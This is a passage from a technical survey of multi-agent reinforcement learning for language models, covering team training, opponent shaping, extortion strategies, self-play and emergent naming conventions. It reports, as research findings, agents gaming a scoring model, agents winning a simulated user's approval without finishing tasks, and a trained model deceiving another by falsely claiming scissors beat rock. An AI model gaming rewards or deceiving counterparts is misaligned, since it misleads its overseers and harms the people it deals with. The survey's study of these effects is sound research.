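On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the full method scored 52.3 and a single agent scored 48.6. The team scored 50.6 without restarts, 47.9 with the division put back, and 45.3 without the influence signal. So the team needed both changes aimed at laziness, removing the division and adding the influence signal, to beat the single agent there.

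The influence signal requires extra computation for every message. The base model rarely produces restarts, so the researchers first trained it on worked solutions into which GPT-4o had inserted faulty steps and restarts. The single agent started from the base model, so some of the team's lead may come from the extra examples.

With a more obvious remedy, in which a separate model scored every turn, training collapsed after about 30 steps, probably because the agents learned to exploit the scorer.

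### Thirty-six teams against one trained agent

Laziness in one system doesn't show how often team training is worthwhile. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, compared three kinds of team:

- **Loop:** a generator answers, and an evaluator either accepts the answer or sends it back with comments. The generator gets up to three turns in mathematics and two in coding.
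- **Voting:** three voters answer independently, and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers.
- **Orchestrated team:** an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers write solutions, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

They trained each kind with three sizes of Qwen3 (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters), on mathematics and on coding, and with shared and with separate policies, for a total of 36 training runs. With separate policies, each type of role had its own, so the three voters still shared one policy and so did the three workers. Every role received a reward of 1 if the team's final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

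All 36 teams improved on their untrained versions. In mathematics with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, for example, the loop with separate policies rose from 28.7% to 57.6%. But a single agent trained in the same way rose from 25.9% to 49.9%, and it could then play every role in an untrained team. Comparing the trained team with this arrangement shows what the roles gained from being trained together. The table gives the trained team's lead in percentage points:

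| Team and policies | Maths, 0.6B | Maths, 1.7B | Maths, 4B | Code, 0.6B | Code, 1.7B | Code, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, separate | +6.7 | +9.1 | +3.3 | +4.0 | +3.1 | −9.0 |
| Loop, shared | −3.3 | +2.1 | −6.1 | +1.9 | −3.4 | −1.2 |
| Voting, separate | −3.6 | +0.7 | −2.8 | +0.6 | −0.6 | −3.6 |
| Voting, shared | −3.9 | −3.7 | −11.6 | −0.8 | −2.8 | −6.1 |
| Orchestrated, separate | −1.6 | −3.0 | −8.1 | +1.6 | +0.1 | −6.4 |
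| Orchestrated, shared | −6.1 | −6.2 | −6.4 | +0.3 | −2.7 | −8.7 |

The loop with separate policies won by at least 3 points in five of its six runs. No other team led by more than 2.1 points, and Zeng and colleagues treat differences below about 2 points as ties. The loop's one loss was on coding with the largest model, in a run that ended early, at step 160.

### Why the loop did better

In mathematics, the voters, the workers and the generator's first attempts all became less accurate than the single agent trained alone. A team could therefore outperform that agent only if its structure raised accuracy by more than this gap.

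The voting team's aggregator learned to follow the majority in most cases, so voting added little beyond what a simple program could do. Zeng and colleagues also took three answers from the trained single agent and chose the most common one. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, this method scored 57.8% in mathematics, compared with 50.9% for the trained voting team. The orchestrated team's synthesizer behaved similarly. At the same model size, when one answer was clearly the most common among the workers and the synthesizer wrote only an answer, it returned the workers' most common answer in 536 of 538 cases.

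The shared reward also gave voters credit for wrong answers when the rest of the team still reached the right one. In mathematics, about a quarter of the voters' rewarded answers were wrong on average. In a separate run with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Zeng and colleagues rewarded each voter for its own answer, and the team's best score rose from 50.9% to 56.0%.

In the loop, the generator and evaluator adapted to each other, mainly to get around a length limit. In mathematics, the harness cut off every reply at 5,120 tokens. The evaluator learned to send unfinished attempts back. The generator learned to finish its first attempt mainly when its answer was likely to be right, and otherwise to finish on a later turn.

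Near the loop's peak, the largest model got only 40% of first attempts right, but 75% of final answers. The loop produced correct answers for 503 of the 838 wrong first attempts that the limit had cut off, and for none of the 11 that the generator had finished. The evaluator therefore hardly ever corrected faulty reasoning. A fixed rule that continued any unfinished reply worked about as well with the two larger models.

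At the smallest size, the evaluator mattered more, but often because it solved the problem itself. In 344 of the 408 rescued cases, it stated the right answer before the generator did. This resembles ReMA's planner doing the reasoner's job, but here it raised the score.

If the loop mainly provides more room to write, one agent with a higher limit should do nearly as well. Zeng and colleagues tested this in mathematics by letting the trained single agent write up to 15,360 tokens:

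| Model size | Loop, separate policies | Single agent, longer reply | Tokens used by the loop | Tokens used by the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 39.5% | 34.6% | 14,100 | 3,900 |
| 1.7B | 57.6% | 56.4% | 7,500 | 4,100 |
| 4B | 75.2% | 76.3% | 7,600 | 3,600 |

The longer limit removed nearly all of the loop's lead at the two larger sizes, and the single agent used about half as many tokens. Training the roles together still had some effect. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the loop's generator scored 60.4% and the single agent scored 55.9% when both used the fixed rule for continuing unfinished replies.

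Zeng and colleagues ran each of the 36 combinations with one random seed, so they can't say how much a repeat would differ. They also picked each run's best checkpoint using the same problems they used to report its score. After correcting for this choice, the loop beat the best single-agent alternative in mathematics by 3.2 points at the smallest model size and 2.1 at the middle size, but trailed it by 1.1 at the largest. The models were small and solved self-contained problems without tools, so the results may not carry over to teams that search the web or edit a shared project.

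### Short outputs dominate a shared policy

To update a shared policy, the trainer averages the training signal over the tokens in each output, then averages over the outputs of all the roles. Short and long outputs therefore count equally, so each token in a short output counts for more.

In practice, a short output can affect training much more than a long one. This is probably because the signals from different tokens partly cancel when the trainer averages them, and cancel more over thousands of tokens than over a few hundred. In the voting team with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the aggregator wrote 163 tokens on average in mathematics and each voter wrote 2,241. The aggregator produced one output in four but accounted for 76–90% of the gradient, the combined signal that changes the weights. In coding, where the two roles wrote outputs of similar length, the aggregator's share was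 15–33%.

The voters learned slowly as a result. The team with the shared policy took 281 training steps to reach 90% of its gain, compared with 109 for the team with separate policies. Separate policies stop the aggregator's gradient from changing the voters' weights, though they don't make that gradient smaller.

To correct the imbalance, Zeng and colleagues multiplied each output's signal by the ratio of its role's average length to the average length of all outputs. With the lengths above, the overall average is about 1,722 tokens. The aggregator's outputs get a weight of 163/1,722 ≈ 0.09, and the voters' outputs get 2,241/1,722 ≈ 1.30.

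This correction reduced the 281 steps to 136. The team's accuracy reached 49.2% by step 190, when the ordinary shared policy was at 41.1% and the separate policies were at 50.9%, but it then fell to 34.7% by step 300. The ordinary shared policy kept improving and reached 48.6% at step 400. The correction therefore made learning faster without raising peak accuracy much, and it made training less stable.

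### Parallel copies drift under separate policies

Separate policies had the same weakness. The voting team's mathematics score with the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 50.9% at step 190 to 40.7% at step 300. With the largest model, it fell from 68.1% to 54.9%. The orchestrated team's score also fell at both sizes.

The problem begins with how the trainer counts outputs:

1. In each training step, the team makes 8 attempts at each of 64 problems, or 512 attempts in all.
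2. The trainer updates a policy once for every 512 outputs it receives.
3. The aggregator writes one output per attempt, so its policy gets one update.
4. The three voters write 1,536 outputs between them, so their shared policy gets three updates.

The voters' weights then kept moving in a similar direction for longer than random noise would explain. Their word choices became more random, more of their answers hit the length limit, and fewer of their answers were right. The team's success on its training problems also fell, so memorising those problems does not explain the decline.

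The number of updates can't fully explain the decline, because the ordinary shared policy got four updates per training step and stayed stable, presumably because most of its gradient came from the aggregator. It declined only after the length correction shifted the gradient towards the voters. Teamwork isn't necessary for the decline either, since a single role with three updates per step, rewarded for its own answers, fell from 50.2% to 42.8%. Parallel copies aren't always necessary, as the loop with separate policies also declined late in training at this size.

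Zeng and colleagues then combined the voters' 1,536 outputs into one update. The team learned just as fast, scoring 51.1% at step 190, and peaked at 60.9% at step 470, after about two and a half times as many steps as before. The score had fallen 2 points by the last checkpoint, step 500, so the change may only delay the decline. The released code for Dr. MAS already avoids unequal numbers of updates by adjusting the batch size for each model.

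This result also makes the earlier comparison less unfavorable to the voting team. At step 300, the corrected team scored 54.2%, 4 points more than the trained single agent playing every role. The original voting team led that agent by only 0.7 points. Some of the weak results in the table may therefore reflect the training procedure rather than the team's structure. However, the corrected team at that step scored below the 57.8% the single agent reached with three answers and a plain vote.

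### A partner that never changes

If only one agent is trained and the rest are frozen, as Kimi K2.5's sub-agents were, updates to different roles can't interfere with each other. But the trained agent may come to depend on the frozen agents' fixed habits.

Developers can train a customer-service agent by having another language model play the customer. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that such simulated users tend to agree with the agent's errors. The agent can then often earn a high reward by winning the simulated user's approval without completing the task correctly.

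*LOGIGEN* (2026) tested how well agents trained in this way cope with a different user. DeepSeek V3.2 played the user during training, at a temperature of either 0.1, which makes its replies nearly identical, or 1.0, which makes them more varied. GPT-4.1 played the user in the test. The agent trained with the repetitive user improved at first but later got worse with GPT-4.1, even though its results with the training user looked good. The agent trained with the more varied user held up better.

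Raising the temperature is easy, but the replies still come from one model and may share the same patterns. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a broader approach from multi-agent research, which is to train with several different partners. It also cites an Overcooked experiment in which an agent trained with a model of human players could coordinate with real people. How closely a partner resembles real users may therefore matter as much as variety.

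*MIMESIS* (2026) supports this. Its simulated user learned from real conversations to reproduce 13 common patterns of behaviour, and the researchers then froze it. Across eight environments, agents trained with this user did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, whichever of the nine new user models they were tested with. A single frozen partner can therefore work well if it is realistic enough. However, developers need records of human conversations and have to train the simulated user first.

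Making the partner more difficult does not necessarily help. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) tested showing agents only part of the user's replies during training, either throughout, in only some conversations, or on a changing schedule. None of these prepared agents for uninformative users better than training with complete replies did. The missing text included information the agent needed to earn its reward, so the agent may have had little to learn from.

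### When one score is wildly wrong

The reward can also be wrong. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies graders that occasionally give an extreme score. GRPO compares every attempt with the group's mean, so one such score changes the advantage of every other attempt.

Suppose a grader gives four attempts reasonable scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and mistakenly gives a fifth attempt 10. The mean is 2.34, so all four ordinary attempts look worse than average. Comparing them with the median, 0.5, is more sensible:

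| Score | Advantage using the mean | Advantage using the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.56 | −0.08 |
| 0.4 | −0.51 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | −0.48 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.45 | +0.03 |
| 10 (mistake) | +2.00 | +2.48 |

Li and colleagues' estimator is more elaborate than a median. It divides the scores into blocks, estimates the centre of each block, giving less weight to distant scores, and takes the median of these estimates. However, their formula replaces only the mean. If it still divides by the ordinary standard deviation, as in the table, the mistaken score shrinks the differences between the other attempts, and the attempt that received it gets an even stronger push than before.

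The estimator is also less precise than the plain mean when nothing is wrong. Li and colleagues prove that with large samples and well-behaved scores, its variance is π/2 times that of the mean, so a trainer would need about 57% more attempts to estimate the centre equally well.

To test it, they trained pairs of agents that answered a problem, criticised each other's answers and then rewrote their own. Each agent's reward was the score of its rewritten answer plus a share of its partner's improvement. The researchers added noise with frequent extreme values to the scores.

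They report consistent gains over ordinary GRPO, but the results are mixed. In one comparison using a 7-billion-parameter model, the AMC23 score rose from 50.0% to 60.0%, while AIME24 fell from 16.7% to 10.0% and MATH500 stayed at 77.6%. AMC23 has only 40 problems and AIME24 has 30, so these changes amount to four more problems solved on AMC23 and two fewer on AIME24.

The method would make little difference when the reward is always 0 or 1, as it is for Zeng and colleagues' team, because such a reward can't be extreme. It also can't correct for a grader that makes the same mistake on most attempts, because the median then shifts along with the scores.

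## Training agents whose interests conflict

Agents that work for different owners have no common reward. Training each agent to maximise its own reward may leave them all worse off than if they had cooperated, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The arithmetic is simplest with the payoffs that Weis and colleagues use: 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 2 and −1 when one agent defects alone. With these payoffs, cooperating costs an agent 1 point and gives its partner 2. If A cooperates in a share p of rounds and B in a share q, their average points per round are

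A: 2q − p

B: 2p − q

An ordinary learner treats its partner's behaviour as fixed. If A's probability of cooperating, p, is fixed, B gains by lowering its own probability of cooperating, q. Likewise, A gains by lowering p if q is fixed. Both therefore drift towards defection, and each earns 0 instead of the 1 it would earn if both cooperated.

B's best choice can change if A responds to B's moves. Suppose A cooperates with probability a after B cooperates and b after B defects. Over a long game, A's cooperation rate is p = b + (a − b)q, where q is B's cooperation rate, so B earns 2b + [2(a − b) − 1]q. Cooperating more often increases B's payoff only if the gap a − b is greater than 1/2. Tit-for-tat has a gap of 1. An agent that moves at random has a gap of 0, so agents that start training with random moves learn to defect against each other.

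Unlike agents that start with random behaviour, many language models cooperate readily before training. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether this keeps them from learning to defect. They used a form of GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models against copies of themselves, with each player maximising its own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models' payoffs started above the level for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. The models also became greedy in two bargaining games.

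### Shaping how a partner learns

In opponent shaping, an agent takes account of how its own behaviour will change what its partner learns. Suppose a and b are both 0.5, and B cooperates half the time whatever A does. B is about to change q by 0.2 times the slope of its own reward, 2(a − b) − 1. The table shows how A's reward responds to small changes in a and b, per unit of change:

| Change in A's policy | If B stays fixed | After B's next update |
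|---|---|---|
| Raise a (cooperate more after cooperation) | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Raise b (cooperate more after defection) | −0.5 | −1.5 |

An ordinary learner therefore lowers both probabilities. A learner that looks past B's update raises a and lowers b, which moves it towards tit-for-tat.

LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this calculation by differentiating through the partner's update. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), its inventors were surprised when two LOLA agents rediscovered tit-for-tat. But the method requires an assumed learning rule for the partner, its second derivatives are noisy, and it accounts for only one update ahead. Its complexity also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which Piche and colleagues consider impractical for language models. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent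 Shaping* (2026) differentiates through the partner's beliefs instead of its parameters.

Another family of methods treats many of the partner's updates as one long game. In M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping, 2022), the partner updates its policy after each episode, and the other agent, the shaper, maximises its total reward over all the episodes. The shaper can accept a poor result early if that teaches the partner behaviour that brings the shaper more reward later. It doesn't need to know the partner's learning rule, but it has to watch the partner learn many times. Meulemans and colleagues' method also avoids second derivatives. Its agents read long histories that contain evidence of how their partners learned.

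### A worked extortion strategy

Shaping does not have to lead to a fair result. Suppose cooperating gives the other agent 2 points and takes 1 point from the agent that cooperates. If A cooperates 80% of the time after B cooperates and never after B defects, then over a long game A's cooperation rate p is 0.8 times B's rate q, whatever pattern B follows. A earns an average of 2q − 0.8q = 1.2q points per round, and B earns 1.6q − q = 0.6q, half as much.

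| How often B cooperates | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Always | 1.2 | 0.6 |

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player can use a strategy that always earns it twice as much as its opponent, even though the opponent's best response is to cooperate every time. These extortion strategies also work against people. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played long games against an opponent they knew was a computer, and more than half of the extorting programs ended with an average above the score for mutual cooperation.

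Two extorters earn nothing together, because p = 0.8q and q = 0.8p can both hold only if p and q are 0. But each could gain by cooperating more, because the other returns 80% of its cooperation. Each extra unit of cooperation loses the agent 1 point and brings back 1.6.

*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) found a similar effect in simulated populations whose members copied successful strategies. Extorters helped the populations escape mutual defection, and excluding extortion strategies lowered average payoffs at every population size tested. In large populations, generous strategies eventually replaced the extorters, but in the smallest populations extortion could persist.

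### Cooperation from a mixed pool of partners

Meulemans and colleagues had already explained cooperation between learning agents as the result of mutual extortion, but they used two kinds of agents, one that learned quickly and one that slowly shaped the fast learner. In February 2026, Weis and colleagues at Google asked whether ordinary training could produce the same result without this division.

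Each agent played half of its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Agents were not told which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer it from the partner's moves.

The researchers used two training methods. In A2C, a standard method, each agent maximises its own reward. In predictive policy improvement (PPI), a network learns to predict the moves and rewards in a game. The agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead, shifts its choices towards the moves that do best, and retrains the network on the resulting games. With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other, on average over ten random seeds.

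Two changes to the set-up each led to mutual defection instead:

- **No fixed strategies.** The agents trained only against another learner, so they had little reason to learn how to adapt to different partners.
- **Labelled partners.** The agents received a fixed partner's exact probabilities, or a signal that the partner was a learner, at the start of each game. They no longer had to infer anything from its moves, and could probably learn a separate policy for other learners that did not respond to them.

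Weis and colleagues then tested the explanation one step at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify a new partner during the game and move to a best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, making the frozen agent cooperate on unfair terms. The frozen agent's weights could not change, so the extorter was exploiting its in-context learning.
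3. They trained two of these extorters against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and weight updates then made this cooperation part of their policies.

The fixed strategies in the mixed pool keep the agents adaptable, which lets other learners shape their behavior.

The evidence is stronger for PPI than for A2C. In step 2, the A2C agent exploited its partner irregularly, which looked more like exploiting a peculiar weakness than following a steady extortion strategy. In step 3, pairs of A2C agents first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to mutual defection.

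All the agents were small recurrent networks with a memory of 128 numbers, playing a game with two moves. Weis and colleagues conjecture that the result could extend to large language models, which already learn in context and train on varied data. But training on varied text differs from training with varied partners, and the models that Piche and colleagues trained still learned to defect when they played only copies of themselves, although they too could learn in context.

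### A language model that exploits another's training

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the long-game approach to language models. Both players were Gemma 2 models with 2 billion parameters, trained with PPO. The ordinary learner received the rules and the latest pair of moves, and updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The shaper also received a running count of how often each pair of moves had occurred. It updated its weights only after five episodes, to maximise its total reward across all five.

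| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other if they differ. In Chicken, each driver wants the other to swerve, and both suffer if neither does. The shaper exploited its partner in the first three games. In the Stag Hunt, where the two players' interests agree, it led both to the better equilibrium, which 90% of ordinary pairs had failed to reach. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of the current episode didn't have the same effect, so the extra information alone can't explain the shaper's success.

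In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper did more than extort its partner. An extorter's victim does best by giving in, but this partner would have done better by always defecting, which earns at least 1 point a round. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the partner kept cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly. By then the partner may have tried defection too rarely to learn that it would earn it more.

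The shaper did almost as well against partners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, but the researchers trained a new shaper for each of these rates. They tested every shaper only with the partner it had trained beside, so the scores don't show whether it could exploit a partner it hadn't trained with. The agents also could not talk, since each move was a single token.

### Training language models to reciprocate

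Piche and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate without letting others exploit them. They used Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that changes only how training calculates a move's advantage. Leaving out discounting, the new advantage is

A_own + β × A_partner × (sum of the agent's own earlier advantages)

Suppose β is 1 and a generous move has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for its partner. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to +1, the total is −1 + (1 × 2) = +1, and training makes the move more likely. If they add up to −1, the total is −1 + (−1 × 2) = −3, and training makes the move less likely. The agent therefore learns to help its partner when the game has gone well for the agent, and to withhold help otherwise. The trainer needs to know both players' rewards, but the finished agent does not.

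The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on the prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games. In one, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking, and both know what each item is worth to the other. The other game, Trust-and-Split, requires communication. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and they divide ten coins, each worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to take. If the winner of each round takes all the coins and the players win equally often, they average 50 points each per round. If both always demand everything, they split the coins evenly and average 27.5.

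The table shows average points per round, with the first-named agent's score first. The cooperator in Trust-and-Split is a model trained to maximise the players' combined reward.

| Pairing | Items, no messages | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy agent | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
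| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |

The trained agents lost little to greedy partners and did much better with each other than greedy agents did. They also took advantage of partners that always cooperated, so they had not simply learned to be fair. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with each other and with cooperators, and against a constant defector they lost only the first round. Prompting an untrained model to play something like tit-for-tat also worked in the prisoner's dilemma, but not reliably in the bargaining games.

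When Piche and colleagues removed the shaping term, every run ended in greedy play, although the agents still sometimes trained against stored earlier versions of themselves. This suggests that a little variety among opponents is not enough to prevent greedy play. It does not refute Weis and colleagues' conjecture, because an agent's earlier versions are much less varied than a pool of random strategies.

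Training was also unreliable. Two of the eight runs with the full method ended in greedy play. With the same settings, all three runs of another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down in Trust-and-Split and produced malformed text.

### Self-play in competitive games

Other researchers use conflict between agents mainly to improve a model's reasoning. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to play both sides of three zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss: tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a simple negotiation game. Because the model plays against itself, its opponent improves as it does.

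Like Dr. MAS, SPIRAL compares each result with the usual result for the same role, because some roles make winning easier, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy on other tasks fell.

The researchers then tested the models on eight sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions, none of which they had used in training. The table compares self-play with training on records of games by a stronger model:

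| Model | Before training | Copying recorded games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

All the large gains were in base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The other two models improved by only 2.0 and 1.4 points, so self-play may partly have taught the base models to use abilities they already had. The game results fit this explanation. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the self-trained 4-billion-parameter model averaged a 59.5% win rate across games that included three it had not trained on. The base model won 18.7%, but the instruction-trained version won 57.6% without self-play.

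Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, trained Qwen3-4B on simple versions of tic-tac-toe, poker and a cooperative card game, Hanabi, then tested it on harder related games, such as Connect Four and a larger poker game. They also placed the trained model in two existing kinds of team. Its average score on seven question sets rose from 72.5 to 76.0 in a debate team and from 79.1 to 82.2 in a cooperative AutoGen team. The largest gain in the AutoGen team was 10 points on AIME, or three more problems out of 30.

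Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for teamwork. The evidence for the teamwork claim is weak, because the model trained only on poker scored the same in the AutoGen team as the one trained only on the cooperative game Hanabi.

Both studies found that training against a fixed opponent transferred less well to other games. Training against a fixed expert made Yuan and colleagues' tic-tac-toe model better at tic-tac-toe, where it scored 88.0 instead of 75.3 when it moved first, but worse at Connect Four, where it scored 20.4 instead of 30.7. The poker model trained this way scored 0 in every game except the one it trained on.

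None of these games tests whether self-interested agents can sustain cooperation. In zero-sum games, cooperation cannot increase the players' total reward, and in Hanabi the players share the same reward, so their interests don't conflict.

### New partners and exploiters

A stricter test of cooperation is to freeze an agent and train another to take advantage of it. Piche and colleagues first froze GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, and trained a much smaller 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against it in Trust-and-Split. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. The Qwen model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore have the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

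New exploiters trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned them more. This is good evidence that the agents' reciprocity works against opponents other than copies of themselves. However, the exploiters learned through ordinary reinforcement learning, and a different training method might find weaknesses that they missed.

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with small networks. They trained a learning rule called DUOS alongside copies of itself, ordinary learners and fixed strategies, then entered it in tournaments against other shaping methods. In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS had the highest average score, although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings.

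DUOS behaved differently with different partners. By the end of its games with an ordinary learner, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match, the learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds. The learner's high rate of cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS's policy changed over time. When two copies of DUOS played each other, they cooperated in 99.8% of rounds by the end, and copies from separate training runs also learned to cooperate.

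M-FOS and SHAPER, a simpler version of it, often did badly against copies of themselves. When M-FOS played itself in the prisoner's dilemma, its score was close to the lowest in the tournament, but a version trained partly against other learning copies cooperated almost fully. In Chicken, M-FOS and SHAPER usually did not swerve. DUOS, which had trained only on the prisoner's dilemma, did not swerve against them either, so those games mostly ended in crashes. Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and SHAPER had learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against ordinary learners.

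Training against exploiters helped DUOS in matching pennies, cutting what an opponent could gain from 0.376 to 0.144 points a round. Lee and colleagues left Advantage Alignment out of the tournaments because their reproduction of it did not pass their checks. Advantage Alignment's results with Qwen have therefore still not been compared with those of other shapers.

Freezing an agent's weights also prevents a shaper from influencing them. If its owner keeps training it on its interactions with other agents, it remains vulnerable to shaping, as the Gemma model that learned to accept 0.10 points a round was. Piche and colleagues tested exploiters only against frozen agents, so their results don't show whether learned reciprocity would survive a shaper while training continues.

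## Conventions, prices and cooperation in larger groups

A large group of agents can settle on a pattern that nobody trained or told them to produce, even if their weights stay fixed. Each agent reacts to what it has seen, and its reaction becomes part of what the others see. An option with a small early lead can spread this way until every agent uses it.

Agents can also behave alike without influencing each other, so similar behaviour doesn't prove that a group has a norm. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) gives the example of animals that all drink at the same pool because the landscape is dry. Copies of one language model can likewise behave alike because they share their training. Anagnou and Salge propose testing whether behaviour becomes more uniform, whether the uniformity disappears when agents can no longer reward or penalise each other, and whether repeated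 runs from similar starting points end differently.

### How a shared name forms

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. Every agent in a group used the same model. Play went as follows:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each reads the rules, a list of ten letters in random order, and a record of its own last five interactions.
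3. Both name a letter at the same time.
4. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points. If not, each loses 50.
5. The program adds the result to both agents' memories and picks another pair.

Each group came to use a single letter, even though the prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a group. This happened within 15 population rounds for three of the four models and took longer for Llama 2, the oldest. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing among 26 names.

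With only two names to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents repeated a name 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. A name that is slightly more common therefore produces more matches and gains more users, which increases its lead.

### A bias that no single agent shows

Some names became the convention much more often than others, even with models that had shown no significant preference on their first move, so the names were not interchangeable.

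Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this bias using the names Q and M. Llama 3.1's first choice was M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with having no preference. The table shows its choices after two interactions. Each row compares a history with the same history after swapping Q and M.

| First two interactions (agent's name, partner's name) | Then chooses M | Mirror image | Then chooses Q |
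|---|---|---|---|
| Q, M; then M, Q | 54.9% | M, Q; then Q, M | 15.2% |
| Q, M; then M, M | 100.0% | M, Q; then Q, Q | 99.6% |
| Q, Q; then Q, M | 93.6% | M, M; then M, Q | 84.1% |
| M, M; then M, M | 99.9% | Q, Q; then Q, Q | 98.9% |

An agent with no bias would have the same percentage on both sides of each row. This agent favours M in every row, most strongly after two mismatches. The eight histories are about equally likely, so by the third interaction agents choose M 56.3% of the time on average. They then encounter partners choosing M more often, and M's lead grows.

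The model therefore had the bias from the start, but only in how it responds to certain histories, so a test with an empty memory can't detect it. Instruction training doesn't seem to be the cause, because the version of Llama 3.1 without this training developed a strong bias even sooner.

### Overturning a convention

To test how firmly a convention holds, Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with one name and then added agents that always used the other. Once there were enough of these committed agents, the whole group switched. The share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama 2. Experiments with people have put the figure at about 25%. Names that the model favoured were harder to displace, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents.

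In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that the conventions reveal anything about group behaviour. They showed the prompt to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best strategy, and many predicted that play would converge. The agents might therefore be reproducing what their training data contained about such games.

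In their *Reply* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models they questioned all answered as if they were facing a single partner. If agents in a group each stuck to their first successful name, as the models recommended, the group would not reach agreement, because different pairs start with different names. Agents following a memorised script should also ignore a committed minority.

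The reply is convincing about the group but only partly answers the objection. Training may well have taught each agent to repeat what works and to copy its partner after a failure. But training doesn't determine which pairs meet first, so it can't by itself explain why separate runs of the same model end with different names.

### Group size and connections

Chance matters less in larger groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, recorded four models' choice probabilities for every possible memory state and used them to simulate groups far too large to run with live models. Interaction sometimes strengthened agents' individual preferences, sometimes reversed them, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. When the options were "her" and "his", groups of QwQ-32B agents and groups of Phi-4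 agents settled on "her", while GPT-4o groups and Llama 3.1 groups settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly identical tendencies.

As groups grew, one word won more often. For one pair of words, the favoured word's share of GPT-4o runs rose from 62.6% to 100%. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Beyond that size, Anagnou and Salge no longer count the convention as a norm, because every run ends the same way. The agents still influence each other, but their shared habits determine the outcome.

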